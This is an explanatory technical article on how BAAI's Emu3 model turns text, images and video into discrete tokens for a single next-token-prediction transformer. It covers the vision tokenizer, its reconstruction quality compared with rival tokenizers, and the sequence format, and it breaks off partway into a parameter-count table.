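# How Emu3 turns text, images and video into one next-token prediction problem

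## What Emu3 is and which systems it set out to replace

Emu3 is an artificial intelligence model that writes text, generates images and videos, and answers questions about pictures. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released it in 2024. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Other models already had each of these abilities, but Emu3's method was unusual. BAAI turned images and videos into strings of symbols, mixed them with ordinary text, and trained one network to predict the next symbol, as the network behind a chatbot does. Nearly every strong image generator of the time used diffusion, a quite different process, and nearly every strong model for interpreting images combined networks that had been trained separately. BAAI's preprint, *Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need* (2024), reports better results than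 well-known systems of both types.

BAAI decided on the project in February 2024. The code repository, BAAI's *Emu3* (2024), dates from 26 September of that year, and the preprint of *Emu3* came out a day later. The public launch followed on 21 October, as Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) reported. A version went online in the journal *Nature* on 28 January 2026, according to Liang Qiangang (2026) in *国产AI大模型密集上新*, a Securities Times report that cites the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) also lists Emu3 among papers that appeared on 28 and 29 January. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, an interview in English with the institute's chairman, gives the date as February 2026, which is probably when the printed issue came out.

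By then BAAI had a newer model, a 34-billion-parameter successor presented in *Emu3.5* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) on 30 October 2025. Huang confirms in the Geopolitechs interview that the *Nature* work is based on the original Emu3 of 2024, though the article also covers a version that controls a robot. This account draws on the preprint, the published code, and interviews and press coverage of the *Nature* version.

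Calling Emu3 "one network" needs two qualifications. First, the vision tokenizer, which translates between pixels and symbols, is a different network that BAAI trained separately. Second, *Emu3* describes further training in two directions after the shared training, one for making images and videos and one for answering questions about images. Emu3 is therefore unified more in its design and long first phase of training than in the finished models.

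### Tokens, transformers and next-token prediction

A token is one item from a fixed list of symbols, and the model processes and predicts tokens one at a time. In text, a token is usually a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to each token in a sequence, given all the tokens before it.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She filled the kettle and put it on the stove." Given everything up to the last "the", the model might assign "stove" a probability of 0.60, "table" 0.15, "counter" 0.05 and "moon" 0.0001, with the rest spread thinly over all the other words. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next word, here −ln 0.60, or about 0.5. If the sentence had ended in "counter", the penalty would have been −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training then shifts every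 parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This happens at each position of each sequence, over an enormous body of text, and nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the right answers.

The procedure looks too modest to produce much. But the probability of a whole sequence is just the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

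A model that predicted the right probabilities at every step would therefore have captured the whole distribution of sequences, including whatever grammar, facts and reasoning make one continuation more likely than another. The same model can also generate a sequence by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the sequence, and repeating. Models that generate each token conditioned on the ones before it are called autoregressive.

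The network that makes the predictions is a transformer. In Emu3, it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and then passes the vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each position's vector with those of all earlier positions, gives each earlier position a weight, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. In the kettle sentence, attention lets the final "the" use information from "kettle" and "put", which is why "stove" gets a higher probability than "moon". After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

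In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang uses the example of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a long eighteenth-century Chinese novel in which understanding a character means connecting clues from dozens of chapters. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, while a transformer represents it according to the passage it appears in.

The formula above applies to any sequence of items from a fixed list, not only to words. OpenAI had trained its GPT models on next-token prediction since 2018, and BAAI bet that the same principle would work beyond text. Jin Haotian (2026), in *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, an article for Guangming Daily, reports that Huang compared the idea to a word-chain game in which the pieces may come from a sentence, a photograph or a robot's movement. According to the preprint, Emu3 keeps the standard transformer architecture of a language model such as Meta's Llama 2 and mainly lengthens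 the list of tokens, to 184,622 entries, of which 32,768 stand for pieces of images and video.

Text already comes as symbols, but an image is a grid of colour values, and any set of symbols invented to represent it will lose some detail. In 2024 most developers avoided this problem by keeping images in continuous form and building special components to handle them.

### The generator: text encoder, denoising network, image decoder

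A diffusion model generates output by starting with noise and removing it over repeated steps. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family of diffusion models, has three main parts.

The text encoder is a pretrained network that converts the user's prompt into vectors but does not generate the image. The comparison in *Emu3* lists the encoder each rival uses. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL use encoders from CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI network, while PixArt-alpha and Stable Diffusion 3 use Flan-T5-XXL, a Google language model.

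The denoising network does most of the work. To train it, developers compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$, and blend in random noise $\epsilon$ to get

$$z_t=a_t z_0+b_t\epsilon$$

where a larger $t$ means more noise and less image. The network receives the noisy grid, the value of $t$ and the prompt's vectors $c$, and has to estimate the noise. Its penalty is the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$. To make a new picture, the system begins with pure noise, estimates the noise in it, takes some of that away, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Since the prompt influences every estimate, the grid drifts toward an image that fits the words.

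The third part, the image decoder, expands the finished grid into pixels.

Each diffusion step revises the whole picture, so any part can change until the end, whereas an autoregressive model can't revise a token once it has generated it. This advantage is a large part of why people in 2024 thought of diffusion as the natural way to make images. Video generators also used diffusion; the preprint cites OpenAI's Sora as a system that makes video from noise.

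In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang grants that diffusion is excellent for realistic images and video. He objects that it doesn't capture relationships between the things in a scene, and that it can't model language, which depends entirely on such relationships. The claim about language is too strong, since LLaDA, a 2025 language model the same size as Emu3, writes by a form of diffusion. It starts from a fully masked text and fills in the words over several passes. A narrower claim holds up better. In 2024 the good image generators were not also good language models, so anyone who wanted both had to run two systems.

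### The reader: vision encoder, connecting layer, language model

Systems that answered questions about images were usually compositional, meaning they joined a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into continuous vectors that represent its meaning. LLaVA, an open model that many groups copied, is the standard example of a compositional system.

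LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on several hundred million captioned images from the web. CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Training pushed each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. The image network therefore learned to keep what a caption would mention, such as a dog, a beach or a birthday, but training did little to make it keep details like the exact texture of the sand. In LLaVA, this network produces a few hundred vectors per picture, one for each small square patch.

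A language model can't use those vectors directly, because they have the wrong length and come from a space it wasn't trained on. So a connecting layer, which can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, maps each of them into the space of the language model's word vectors. Developers train this layer on captioned images, then usually train it together with the language model on questions and answers about images.

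The last part, the language model, receives the converted vectors followed by the user's question, processes them as one sequence, and generates its answer by ordinary next-token prediction.

This arrangement works and needs little new training, because the two components that take the most compute to train already exist. But it can take images only as input and can't produce them, because the language model's vocabulary contains no image tokens. The diffusion generator makes images from text but can't describe an image it is given. Although both designs used CLIP, they shared no components, because Stable Diffusion used its text encoder and LLaVA used its image encoder.

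### What BAAI had against them

In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang doesn't deny that specialised designs do well on specialised problems, but he argues that a field which needs a new architecture for every kind of data isn't on its way to general intelligence. He presents this as a conviction about where AI research should go. He says the extension from language to all other data was "still just our belief" until experiments supported it.

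There is also a practical argument that doesn't depend on any view about general intelligence. Years of engineering have gone into software for training language models across thousands of chips and serving them to users quickly. If images and video are only more tokens, all of that engineering applies to them too. *Emu3* argues that focusing only on tokens simplifies the design and makes both training and use easier to scale. Jin reports a related point from the team, that dividing the work among separate models increases the effort of coordinating them.

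The borrowed parts were useful, however, because they were already trained. A CLIP encoder had learned from a vast number of captioned images, and a pretrained language model could already write. BAAI gave up both and trained its transformer from scratch, so Emu3 had to learn from its own data what its rivals got from pretrained parts. In early 2024, there was little evidence on whether the simpler design was worth giving up that prior training.

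### Earlier attempts at a single model

In 2021, OpenAI's original DALL-E already generated images by predicting image tokens with a transformer, before the field, including OpenAI, switched to diffusion. BAAI's original Emu, released in 2023, was an existing language model further trained to predict visual vectors as well as words, but it still relied on a diffusion model to turn those vectors into images.

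Two systems from August 2024 integrated text and image generation more closely. Transfusion, from Meta, is a single transformer trained to predict the next token in text and to remove noise from images. Show-o, from researchers in Singapore, is built on a small pretrained language model and learned to produce images by filling in masked image tokens over several rounds, a method related to diffusion that works on discrete tokens. *Emu3* groups Emu, Transfusion and Show-o under the label "Autoregressive meets diffusion".

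BAAI wanted to eliminate diffusion, which Transfusion kept. Its objection to these hybrids can't have been mainly about image quality, because Transfusion scores 0.63 on GenEval in the preprint's own comparison, against 0.55 for SDXL. GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects, colours and numbers that the prompt asked for. Transfusion and Show-o also couldn't have prompted the project, since both appeared six months after BAAI had committed to it. The preprint's introduction lists only Emu and Chameleon as the early attempts that fell short.

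Chameleon, which Meta published in May 2024, had already done most of what Emu3 proposed. It turns images into discrete tokens, mixes them with text tokens, and trains one transformer from scratch to predict the next token, with no diffusion model or CLIP encoder. But it didn't handle video, and its images weren't good enough. The Emu3 preprint lists it at 0.39 on GenEval, well below SDXL. BAAI bet that the fault lay in Chameleon's execution, though the score could also be taken as evidence that next-token prediction doesn't suit images. Chameleon represents a 512 × 512 image with 1,024 tokens, while Emu3 uses 4,096 and chooses them from a vocabulary four times as large, which may account for part of the gap between the two systems.

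## Turning images and video into discrete tokens

Emu3's transformer works only with tokens, which the vision tokenizer converts to and from pixels. As a result, Emu3 can't answer questions about details that the tokenizer discards or draw anything that the tokenizer can't rebuild.

Emu3's tokenizer has to represent an image as a much shorter sequence than its raw colour values while keeping what people would notice. Those values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so they are already discrete and could in principle serve as tokens. But a 512 × 512 image has 786,432 of them, three per pixel, which is six times the longest sequence that Emu3's transformer can process. Most of them also add very little, because a pixel usually has almost the same colour as its neighbour.

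### Finding the nearest codebook entry

Emu3's tokenizer uses vector quantization, an older compression technique that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built into a trainable neural network in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder first shrinks the image to a coarser grid with a short vector at each position. The encoder consists mostly of convolutions, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the input and use the same weights at every position.

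The tokenizer also has a codebook, a fixed list of $K$ learned vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$. It compares each encoder vector $z_e$ with every entry and keeps the closest:

$$k=\arg\min_j\lVert z_e-e_j\rVert_2,\qquad z_q=e_k$$

The index $k$ is the vision token. A decoder looks up the vector $e_k$ for each token and expands the grid of vectors back into a full image.

If a toy codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2) for an image patch, the squared distances to the entries are 0.05, 1.45 and 5.05. The first entry is the closest, so the patch becomes token 1 and the decoder receives (1, 0). A neighbouring patch with the encoder vector (1.1, −0.1) also becomes token 1, so the decoder can distinguish the two patches only by the tokens around them.

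The encoder's layers mix information from neighbouring positions, and the released code for Emu3's tokenizer also includes attention across the whole frame. The same vision token can therefore produce different pixels in different places, depending on the tokens around it.

### Training across the lookup

Training a network requires gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The nearest-entry lookup blocks these gradients because a small change to (0.9, 0.2) leaves (1, 0) as the nearest entry, so the decoder's output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. A larger change may select a different entry, which makes the output jump.

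Van den Oord and his co-authors ignored the lookup when computing gradients, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. They calculated how the decoder's input $z_q$ should change to reduce the error, then applied the same change to the encoder's output $z_e$. If moving (1, 0) toward (0, 1) would reduce the error, training moves the encoder's (0.9, 0.2) in the same direction, and after enough steps the patch becomes token 2. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

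The shortcut bypasses the codebook, so the reconstruction error can't teach the entries anything. Two further terms in the loss take care of that. With squared pixel error as the measure of reconstruction, the loss is

$$L=\underbrace{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e]-e_k\rVert^2}_{\text{codebook}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\lVert z_e-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2}_{\text{commitment}}$$

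where $x$ is the original image, $\hat x$ is the rebuilt one, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The codebook term and the commitment term measure the same distance but move different things. The codebook term pulls the chosen entry toward the encoder's output, while the commitment term pulls the encoder's output toward the chosen entry.

Without the commitment term, the encoder's outputs could keep growing and the codebook entries might never catch up. van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) adds that the term also helps because the copied gradient is accurate only while the encoder's output and the codebook entry stay close.

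The 2017 experiments used a codebook of 512 entries and a 32 × 32 grid to compress 128 × 128 photographs about 42-fold. The rebuilt images looked slightly blurry, as one would expect from squared pixel error, because averaging the possibilities minimizes the expected error when an edge's position is uncertain. The paper suggested that a loss closer to human perception might help, and later tokenizers, including Emu3's, use one.

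### How BAAI built its tokenizer

BAAI started from SBER-MoVQGAN, a 270-million-parameter image tokenizer that the Russian developers ai-forever had released and used in the image generator Kandinsky 2.1. Emu3's version doubles the number of codebook entries from 16,384 to 32,768. *Emu3* gives a "latent size" of 4, so each entry is a vector of four numbers.

The "Mo" stands for "modulated" and refers to a change in the decoder that Zheng, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *MoVQ*, proposed. They had noticed that similar patches in one image, such as neighbouring areas of grass, tend to receive the same code, and that ordinary decoders then paint the same small pattern over and over. In their decoder, the codebook vectors adjust the layers' internal values as well as serving as the starting point:

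$$F^{i}=\phi_\gamma(z_q)\,\frac{F^{i-1}-\mu}{\sigma}+\phi_\beta(z_q)$$

Here $F^{i-1}$ holds the values entering a layer, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation, and $\phi_\gamma$ and $\phi_\beta$ are learned functions that compute a scale and a shift from the codebook vector at each location. Two neighbouring patches of grass with the same code get the same scale and shift, but they can still come out different because the layer applies these to values that already differ between locations.

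Zheng and colleagues also gave each grid position four codes. BAAI's tokenizer has the modulated decoder but assigns only one code per position. This simplifies the transformer's prediction task because each position is one token.

SBER-MoVQGAN handled only still images, so BAAI added two temporal residual layers to the encoder and two to the decoder, according to the preprint. These layers are built from 3D convolutions, which, unlike 2D convolutions, combine neighbouring pixels across frames as well as within them. In the code that BAAI (2024) released, the encoder first shrinks every frame separately by a factor of 8 in height and width, then halves the number of time steps twice, so four frames become one grid of tokens.

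The 3D convolutions use only the current group of four frames and earlier ones, so adding footage to the end of a video doesn't change the tokens for earlier frames. This suits a transformer that also works from past to future.

A still image doesn't fit this scheme, so the code repeats it four times, encodes the copies as a short video, and keeps only the first of the four decoded frames.

BAAI trained all of this together on LAION-High-Resolution, a collection of large images from the web, and InternVid, a collection of video clips. *Emu3* lists four losses, and each corrects a weakness that the others leave.

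- **L2 loss** is the squared difference between original and rebuilt pixels. It keeps colours and positions right but tolerates blur.
- **LPIPS** runs both images through a pretrained image-recognition network and compares the network's internal features. A rebuilt brick wall whose texture has shifted by one pixel has a large L2 error but a small LPIPS error, which is closer to how a person would see it.
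- **GAN loss** comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones. The tokenizer trains against it and is penalised whenever the discriminator spots the rebuilt image. Blur is easy to spot, so the decoder learns to produce crisp texture.
- **Commitment loss** is the term described above, which keeps the encoder's vectors near codebook entries.

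The preprint doesn't list a separate codebook loss. BAAI presumably counted it together with the commitment loss, as in the code for VQGAN, the predecessor of MoVQ.

Two of these losses have side effects. LPIPS compares images using a pretrained recognition network, so Emu3's tokenizer depended on one during training, though BAAI could discard it afterwards. The GAN loss rewards plausible detail whether or not it is correct. The decoder therefore invents details that the tokens don't specify, which is harmless for blades of grass in a lawn but a problem for the characters on a car's number plate.

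### How much information the tokens can hold

Since the encoder shrinks height and width by 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid, or 4,096 tokens. Picking one entry out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, because $2^{15}=32{,}768$. The whole image therefore takes

$$4{,}096\times15=61{,}440\ \text{bits}=7{,}680\ \text{bytes}$$

against 786,432 bytes for the raw pixels, which is about 102 times as much. Seen from a single position in the grid, the 8 × 8 pixels that correspond to one token have 192 colour values, or 1,536 bits of raw data, and the token has 15 bits.

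Four frames of video at the same resolution also become 4,096 tokens, a roughly 410-fold reduction from 3,145,728 bytes of raw pixels. A still image uses all 7,680 bytes, while each video frame gets a quarter of that on average. The smaller share matters less than it might seem because consecutive frames are usually very similar, but with fast motion the tokenizer has to encode much more information in the same space.

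The compression over time also makes video feasible for Emu3. Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second is 120 frames. At 512 × 512, those frames become 122,880 tokens, just under the transformer's limit of 131,072. If every frame needed its own 4,096 tokens, the same clip would take 491,520.

These figures also put a hard limit on accuracy. A sequence of 4,096 tokens can take at most $2^{61{,}440}$ different values, so the decoder can produce at most that many of the $2^{6{,}291{,}456}$ possible 512 × 512 pixel grids. Almost all of those grids are meaningless static that nobody needs to represent, and the tokenizer relies on real pictures being a tiny, highly regular subset. Experiments are needed to show how well this works.

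### How close the rebuilt videos come

BAAI tested the tokenizer on 3,172 videos from Pexels, a stock-footage site. The tokenizer rebuilt five seconds of each video, and BAAI sampled eight frames at 12 per second and compared them with the originals at four resolutions. The last column of the table below converts PSNR into error per colour value.

| Resolution | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR in dB (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Error on a scale of 0–255 |
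|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 0.099 | 21.71 | 0.630 | 21 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.109 | 21.59 | 0.622 | 21 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.112 | 22.69 | 0.690 | 19 |
| 720 × 720 | 0.110 | 24.30 | 0.771 | 16 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, restates the mean squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

A 3 dB rise in PSNR means the squared error has halved. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares image features, and BAAI used the same kind of comparison to train the tokenizer, so training had already optimized it for this measure.

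An error of 16 to 21 levels per colour value would be plainly visible if it shifted the whole image evenly, but most of it falls in edges and fine texture, where people notice it less. PSNR and SSIM improve at higher resolutions, while LPIPS hardly changes. The improvement is probably because a token always covers 8 × 8 pixels, which show a smaller and smoother piece of the scene in a larger frame. Larger frames also get more tokens, with 8,100 per four frames at 720 × 720 compared with 256 at 128 × 128.

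BAAI's table includes no other tokenizers, so it doesn't show whether these scores are good. The report on a newer open multimodal model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), tests Emu3's tokenizer on 350 still images from that model's training data. On general pictures, which averaged 8,748 tokens (slightly larger than 720 × 720), it reached 26.55 dB, with an SSIM of 0.784 and an LPIPS of 0.081. That is over 2 dB above BAAI's result for video at a similar size. The test images were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but video would be expected to score lower if four moving frames have to share as many tokens as one still image gets. Charts and diagrams scored highest, at 27.99 dB, and satellite and other geospatial images lowest, at 24.80 dB. Charts are mostly flat colour, while satellite images have fine detail nearly everywhere.

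### Small text and faces

Averages over whole images hide the errors that people care about most. Suppose the tokenizer turns a small 3 on a price label into an 8 by getting ten pixels completely wrong in a 512 × 512 image. The price is now wrong, but at the PSNR that BAAI measured for that resolution, those ten pixels would raise the mean squared error by less than 1%. Faces have the same problem, since a slight change around the eyes can turn one person's face into another's without making it less realistic.

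Before Emu3, the SBER-MoVQGAN repository had already listed faces and text as hard to recover. *TokBench* (2025) measures both by checking whether text in a rebuilt image is still legible and whether a face is still recognizable as the same person, with particular emphasis on small text and faces. As *InsightTok* (2026) explains, a face-recognition network converts the original and rebuilt faces into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, which would be 1 for a perfect match.

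BAAI used this benchmark for Emu3.5's tokenizer. At 512 × 512, Cui and colleagues report that the rebuilt text was correct in 72% of large examples, 40% of medium ones and 13% of small ones. The small-text score was still far higher than those of the other discrete tokenizers in the comparison, such as Chameleon's 0.6%. On faces, Emu3.5's tokenizer scored 0.22 on average, about the same as Chameleon's 0.21 and slightly below the 0.24 for the tokenizer of VAR, another image generator. The paper describes its results on text and faces together as superior, which is true only of text.

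The original Emu3 tokenizer isn't in that comparison. Its finer grid should help, since a letter 16 pixels tall spans two rows of Emu3's tokens but only one row of Emu3.5's. But BAAI trained Emu3.5's tokenizer on extra images full of text and faces, and the preprint describes no such addition for Emu3.

*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) compares two more recent tokenizers on a scanned form, a printed book, signs and product packaging, and both still alter small characters and digits.

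For a model like Emu3, this damage affects both reading and drawing. If the tokens for a receipt don't preserve the total, the transformer can't learn to read it, however long it trains. When the model draws a shop sign, it can reduce the problem by making the letters large.

### Sequence length against codebook size

The simplest way to preserve more detail is to use a finer grid, but Zheng and colleagues point out that this lengthens the sequence that the model has to predict. Halving the width and height of each token's patch quadruples the number of tokens, so generation takes four times as many steps and the attention layers make about sixteen times as many comparisons.

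The alternative is to keep the grid coarse and enlarge the codebook, so that each token carries more information. With $N$ tokens and $K$ codebook entries, the capacity is

$$N\log_2 K\ \text{bits}$$

Enlarging the codebook is an inefficient way to reduce the number of tokens, because doubling its size adds only one bit per token. Representing a 512 × 512 image with 1,024 tokens while keeping Emu3's 61,440 bits would require 60 bits per token, and therefore a codebook with more than a billion billion entries.

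The tokenizers in the table below strike this balance differently. The last two columns are for a 512 × 512 image.

| Tokenizer | Pixels per token | Codebook entries | Bits per token | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (2024) | 16 × 16 | 8,192 | 13 | 1,024 | 1,664 |
| Emu3 (2024) | 8 × 8 | 32,768 | 15 | 4,096 | 7,680 |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | 16 × 16 | 131,072 | 17 | 1,024 | 2,176 |
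| UniWeTok (2026) | 32 × 32 | $2^{128}$ | 128 | 256 | 4,096 |

For Emu3.5, BAAI returned to Chameleon's coarse grid, which cut the number of tokens to a quarter of Emu3's. It quadrupled the codebook, lengthened each entry from 4 numbers to 256, and enlarged the tokenizer to 455 million parameters. A large codebook is hard to use fully because ordinary vector quantization updates only the entries that some encoder vector has selected, so entries that start far from every encoder vector can remain unused. BAAI therefore adopted IBQ, which lets gradients reach every entry at each step. It also trained the tokenizer to match features from SigLIP, a pretrained vision encoder, so that the tokens would carry more meaning.

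Cui and colleagues state that Emu3.5's tokenizer achieves "superior reconstruction quality" with a quarter of Emu3's tokens. The independent measurements in *Apertus 1.5* don't support that. Emu3's tokenizer had better SSIM and LPIPS in all six image categories, and better PSNR in all but geospatial images. Its PSNR was 26.55 dB on general pictures, against 24.00 for Emu3.5, and 26.38 dB on documents, against 23.22. This is expected, since Emu3.5's tokens together hold only 28% as many bits. Emu3.5's tokenizer could still be better at keeping text legible, which PSNR measures badly, but nobody has shown that in a direct comparison with Emu3.

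A tokenizer's accuracy depends on more than its capacity in bits, though. Emu3.5's tokenizer has only 31% more capacity than Chameleon's on the same grid, but it got 42% of all text right on TokBench, compared with 12% for Chameleon's. Most of that gain must have come from the larger network, the better training method and the text-rich data. A tokenizer that uses its codes well can make up for some lost capacity, and BAAI evidently thought the shorter sequences were worth the remaining loss. It still considers 1,024 tokens per image too many and plans to compress further.

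*UniWeTok* (Zhuang, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a tokenizer from ByteDance and several universities, uses one token for each 32 × 32 block of pixels. Each token can take $2^{128}$ values, too many for any computer to store as a codebook of learned vectors. Instead, the encoder produces 128 numbers per position, and the quantizer keeps only their signs. This is equivalent to choosing the nearest vector whose entries are all +1 or −1, without having to list every such vector. For the same image, UniWeTok uses a sixteenth as many tokens as Emu3 but more than half as many bits, and nearly twice as many bits as Emu3.5.

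On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, UniWeTok reached a PSNR of 22.97 dB at about 256 × 256 pixels. Zhuang and colleagues report that it beats most general-purpose tokenizers, but nearly all the tokenizers they compared it with use patches of 16 × 16 or larger. SBER-MoVQGAN, the 8 × 8 tokenizer that BAAI started from, scored 27.04 dB on ImageNet in its developers' test. The two groups may have prepared the images differently, but a 4 dB gap is large. UniWeTok's last stage of training focuses on faces and text.

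Giant codebooks also undermine the simplicity that made tokens attractive. Emu3's transformer generates an image token by computing a score for every entry in the codebook, and each entry takes up parameters in both the transformer and the tokenizer. Emu3.5's 131,072 vision tokens account for about 1.3 billion of its 34 billion parameters. Scoring every token is impossible when there are $2^{128}$ of them. The model that Zhuang and colleagues built on UniWeTok instead follows BitDance, an image generator that produces the bits of each token with a small diffusion process.

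## One sequence format and one training objective

The vision tokenizer turns an image into a grid of tokens, but a transformer processes a single line of them. It has no built-in notion of rows, columns or frames, and nothing in a bare list of tokens marks where a caption ends and a picture begins. BAAI therefore arranges captioned images and videos in a fixed order, which *Emu3* writes like this:

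```
[BOS] caption text [SOV] meta text [SOT] vision tokens [EOV] [EOS]
```

Each bracketed label is a special token that marks a boundary. [BOS] and [EOS] open and close the whole sequence, while [SOV] and [EOV] open and close its visual part. The visual part begins with the meta text, a short note on the picture's format, and [SOT] marks where the vision tokens start. Within the vision tokens, [EOL] ends a row of the grid and [EOF] ends a frame.

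The meta text consists of ordinary characters. In the code that BAAI (2024) released for building these sequences, it gives the height and width of the token grid, such as "64\*64" for a 512 × 512 image or "48\*85" for a widescreen image of about the same area. According to the preprint, the meta text for videos also includes the frame rate and duration. Because this text comes before the vision tokens, a user can set the shape of a new image by changing the numbers.

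Emu3 uses row markers because flattening a grid separates vertically adjacent patches. In a 64-column image, the patch directly above another is 65 tokens earlier in the sequence, counting the marker. In the widescreen image, it is 86 tokens earlier. The transformer's only position information is each token's place in the sequence, so it has to learn from the meta text and the markers which tokens are vertical neighbours.

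This is how many tokens each part takes up for a 512 × 512 image with a 100-token caption:

| Part | Purpose | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| [BOS], [EOS] | Open and close the sequence | 2 |
| Caption text | Describes the image | 100 |
| [SOV], [SOT], [EOV] | Mark off the visual part | 3 |
| Meta text | Gives the grid size, "64\*64" | 5 |
| Vision tokens | Represent the image | 4,096 |
| [EOL] | Ends each of the 64 rows | 64 |
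| [EOF] | Ends the frame | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4,271** |

### Drawing examples and reading examples

Suppose the caption is "A red kettle on a gas stove". In the order above, the model predicts every vision token with the caption already in its context. If it has learned which vision tokens usually accompany "red" and "kettle", it can give the right tokens higher probabilities and lower its penalty. The example therefore trains the model to generate images from descriptions. A diffusion system needs a separate text encoder for this. In Emu3, the caption is an earlier part of the same sequence, and attention carries its information to the vision tokens.

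For part of the dataset, BAAI moved the caption behind the image:

```
[BOS] [SOV] meta text [SOT] vision tokens [EOV] caption text [EOS]
```

The model now has to predict the words with the image in its context. After "A", it should give "red" a higher probability than "blue", which it can only do by using the vision tokens. The same pair now trains the model to read images, without any new component or labels.

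Both orders describe the same joint probability of a caption $c$ and an image $v$, split in different ways:

$$\ln p(c,v)=\ln p(c)+\ln p(v\mid c)=\ln p(v)+\ln p(c\mid v)$$

In theory, a model that had learned the caption-first order perfectly could also caption a photograph, but it would have to compute the photograph's probability under every possible caption and pick the best one, which is impractical. Training with the image first teaches $p(c\mid v)$ directly. The preprint doesn't give the fraction of captions that BAAI moved after the image.

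The released code still uses both orders after training. To generate an image, it ends the prompt right after [SOT], so the model continues with vision tokens. When the task is to answer a question about an image, the code puts the image before the question, and the model continues with an answer.

### How five seconds of video fill the context

A video uses the same template with a much longer middle. Five seconds at 24 frames per second and 512 × 512 pixels take 122,880 vision tokens, in 30 grids of 4,096. Row markers add 1,920 tokens and frame markers another 30, assuming one for each grid, for a total of 124,830. The transformer can process 131,072 tokens at once, which leaves 6,242 for the caption and the remaining markers. That is room for only one more grid, so the longest video possible at this size and frame rate lasts about 5.2 seconds. A longer clip would need smaller frames, fewer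 frames per second or a longer context.

The configuration file in the code BAAI (2024) published for running the model sets a default maximum of 9,216 tokens, enough for one 720 × 720 image and about a thousand tokens of text. The preprint's figure of 131,072 applies to the pre-trained model that handles video.

### A language model's transformer with a longer vocabulary

The vocabulary has 184,622 entries, and BAAI's *tokenization_emu3.py* (2024) contains the list that it comes from. BAAI took 151,643 text pieces from the tokenizer of Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba. Qwen's list also has 3 control tokens and 205 spare slots, some of which BAAI used for [BOS], [EOS], [EOL] and [EOF]. Three new markers for the visual part bring the total to 151,854. The 32,768 vision tokens come after them:

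$$151{,}854+32{,}768=184{,}622$$

BAAI borrowed only the list of text pieces from Qwen, and none of its trained parameters.

Each entry has its own learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The transformer receives only a vision token's index, not its four-number vector from the tokenizer's codebook, so at the start of training, two tokens for nearly identical patches of blue sky are as unrelated as any two random words. The model has to learn that they are alike from the contexts in which they appear, much as a language model learns that "sofa" and "couch" are. LLaVA's language model has a much easier start because it receives vectors derived from CLIP's, which are already similar for similar patches.

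After this first step, the network is a standard language model. Its 32 layers have the same dimensions as those of Meta's Llama 3 8B, although the preprint says the design follows Llama 2. Attention compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector, then uses the results to weight and combine the tokens' value vectors. Each layer of Emu3 runs 32 of these comparisons in parallel, and each set of four shares its keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Sharing saves memory, which matters for long videos because the model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while generating. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for a full context take about 17 GB instead of 69 GB.

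Emu3 encodes position with rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its place in the sequence, so the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Different parts of a vector rotate at different speeds, and a setting called the base determines the slowest speed. With Llama 2's base of 10,000, the slowest part completes a full turn in about 54,000 tokens, less than half the length of Emu3's longest sequences. Emu3 uses a base of 1,000,000, which lengthens that turn to about 5 million tokens, so even the two ends of a video differ by only a small fraction of a turn in the slowest parts.

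The published dimensions determine the number of parameters. The query and output matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, while the shared key and value matrices are 4,096 × 1,024. The network that processes each position separately has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336. BAAI's configuration file shows that the model has one table of vectors for input tokens and a separate table for scoring output tokens, so the total includes two sets of vocabulary parameters.

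| Component | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
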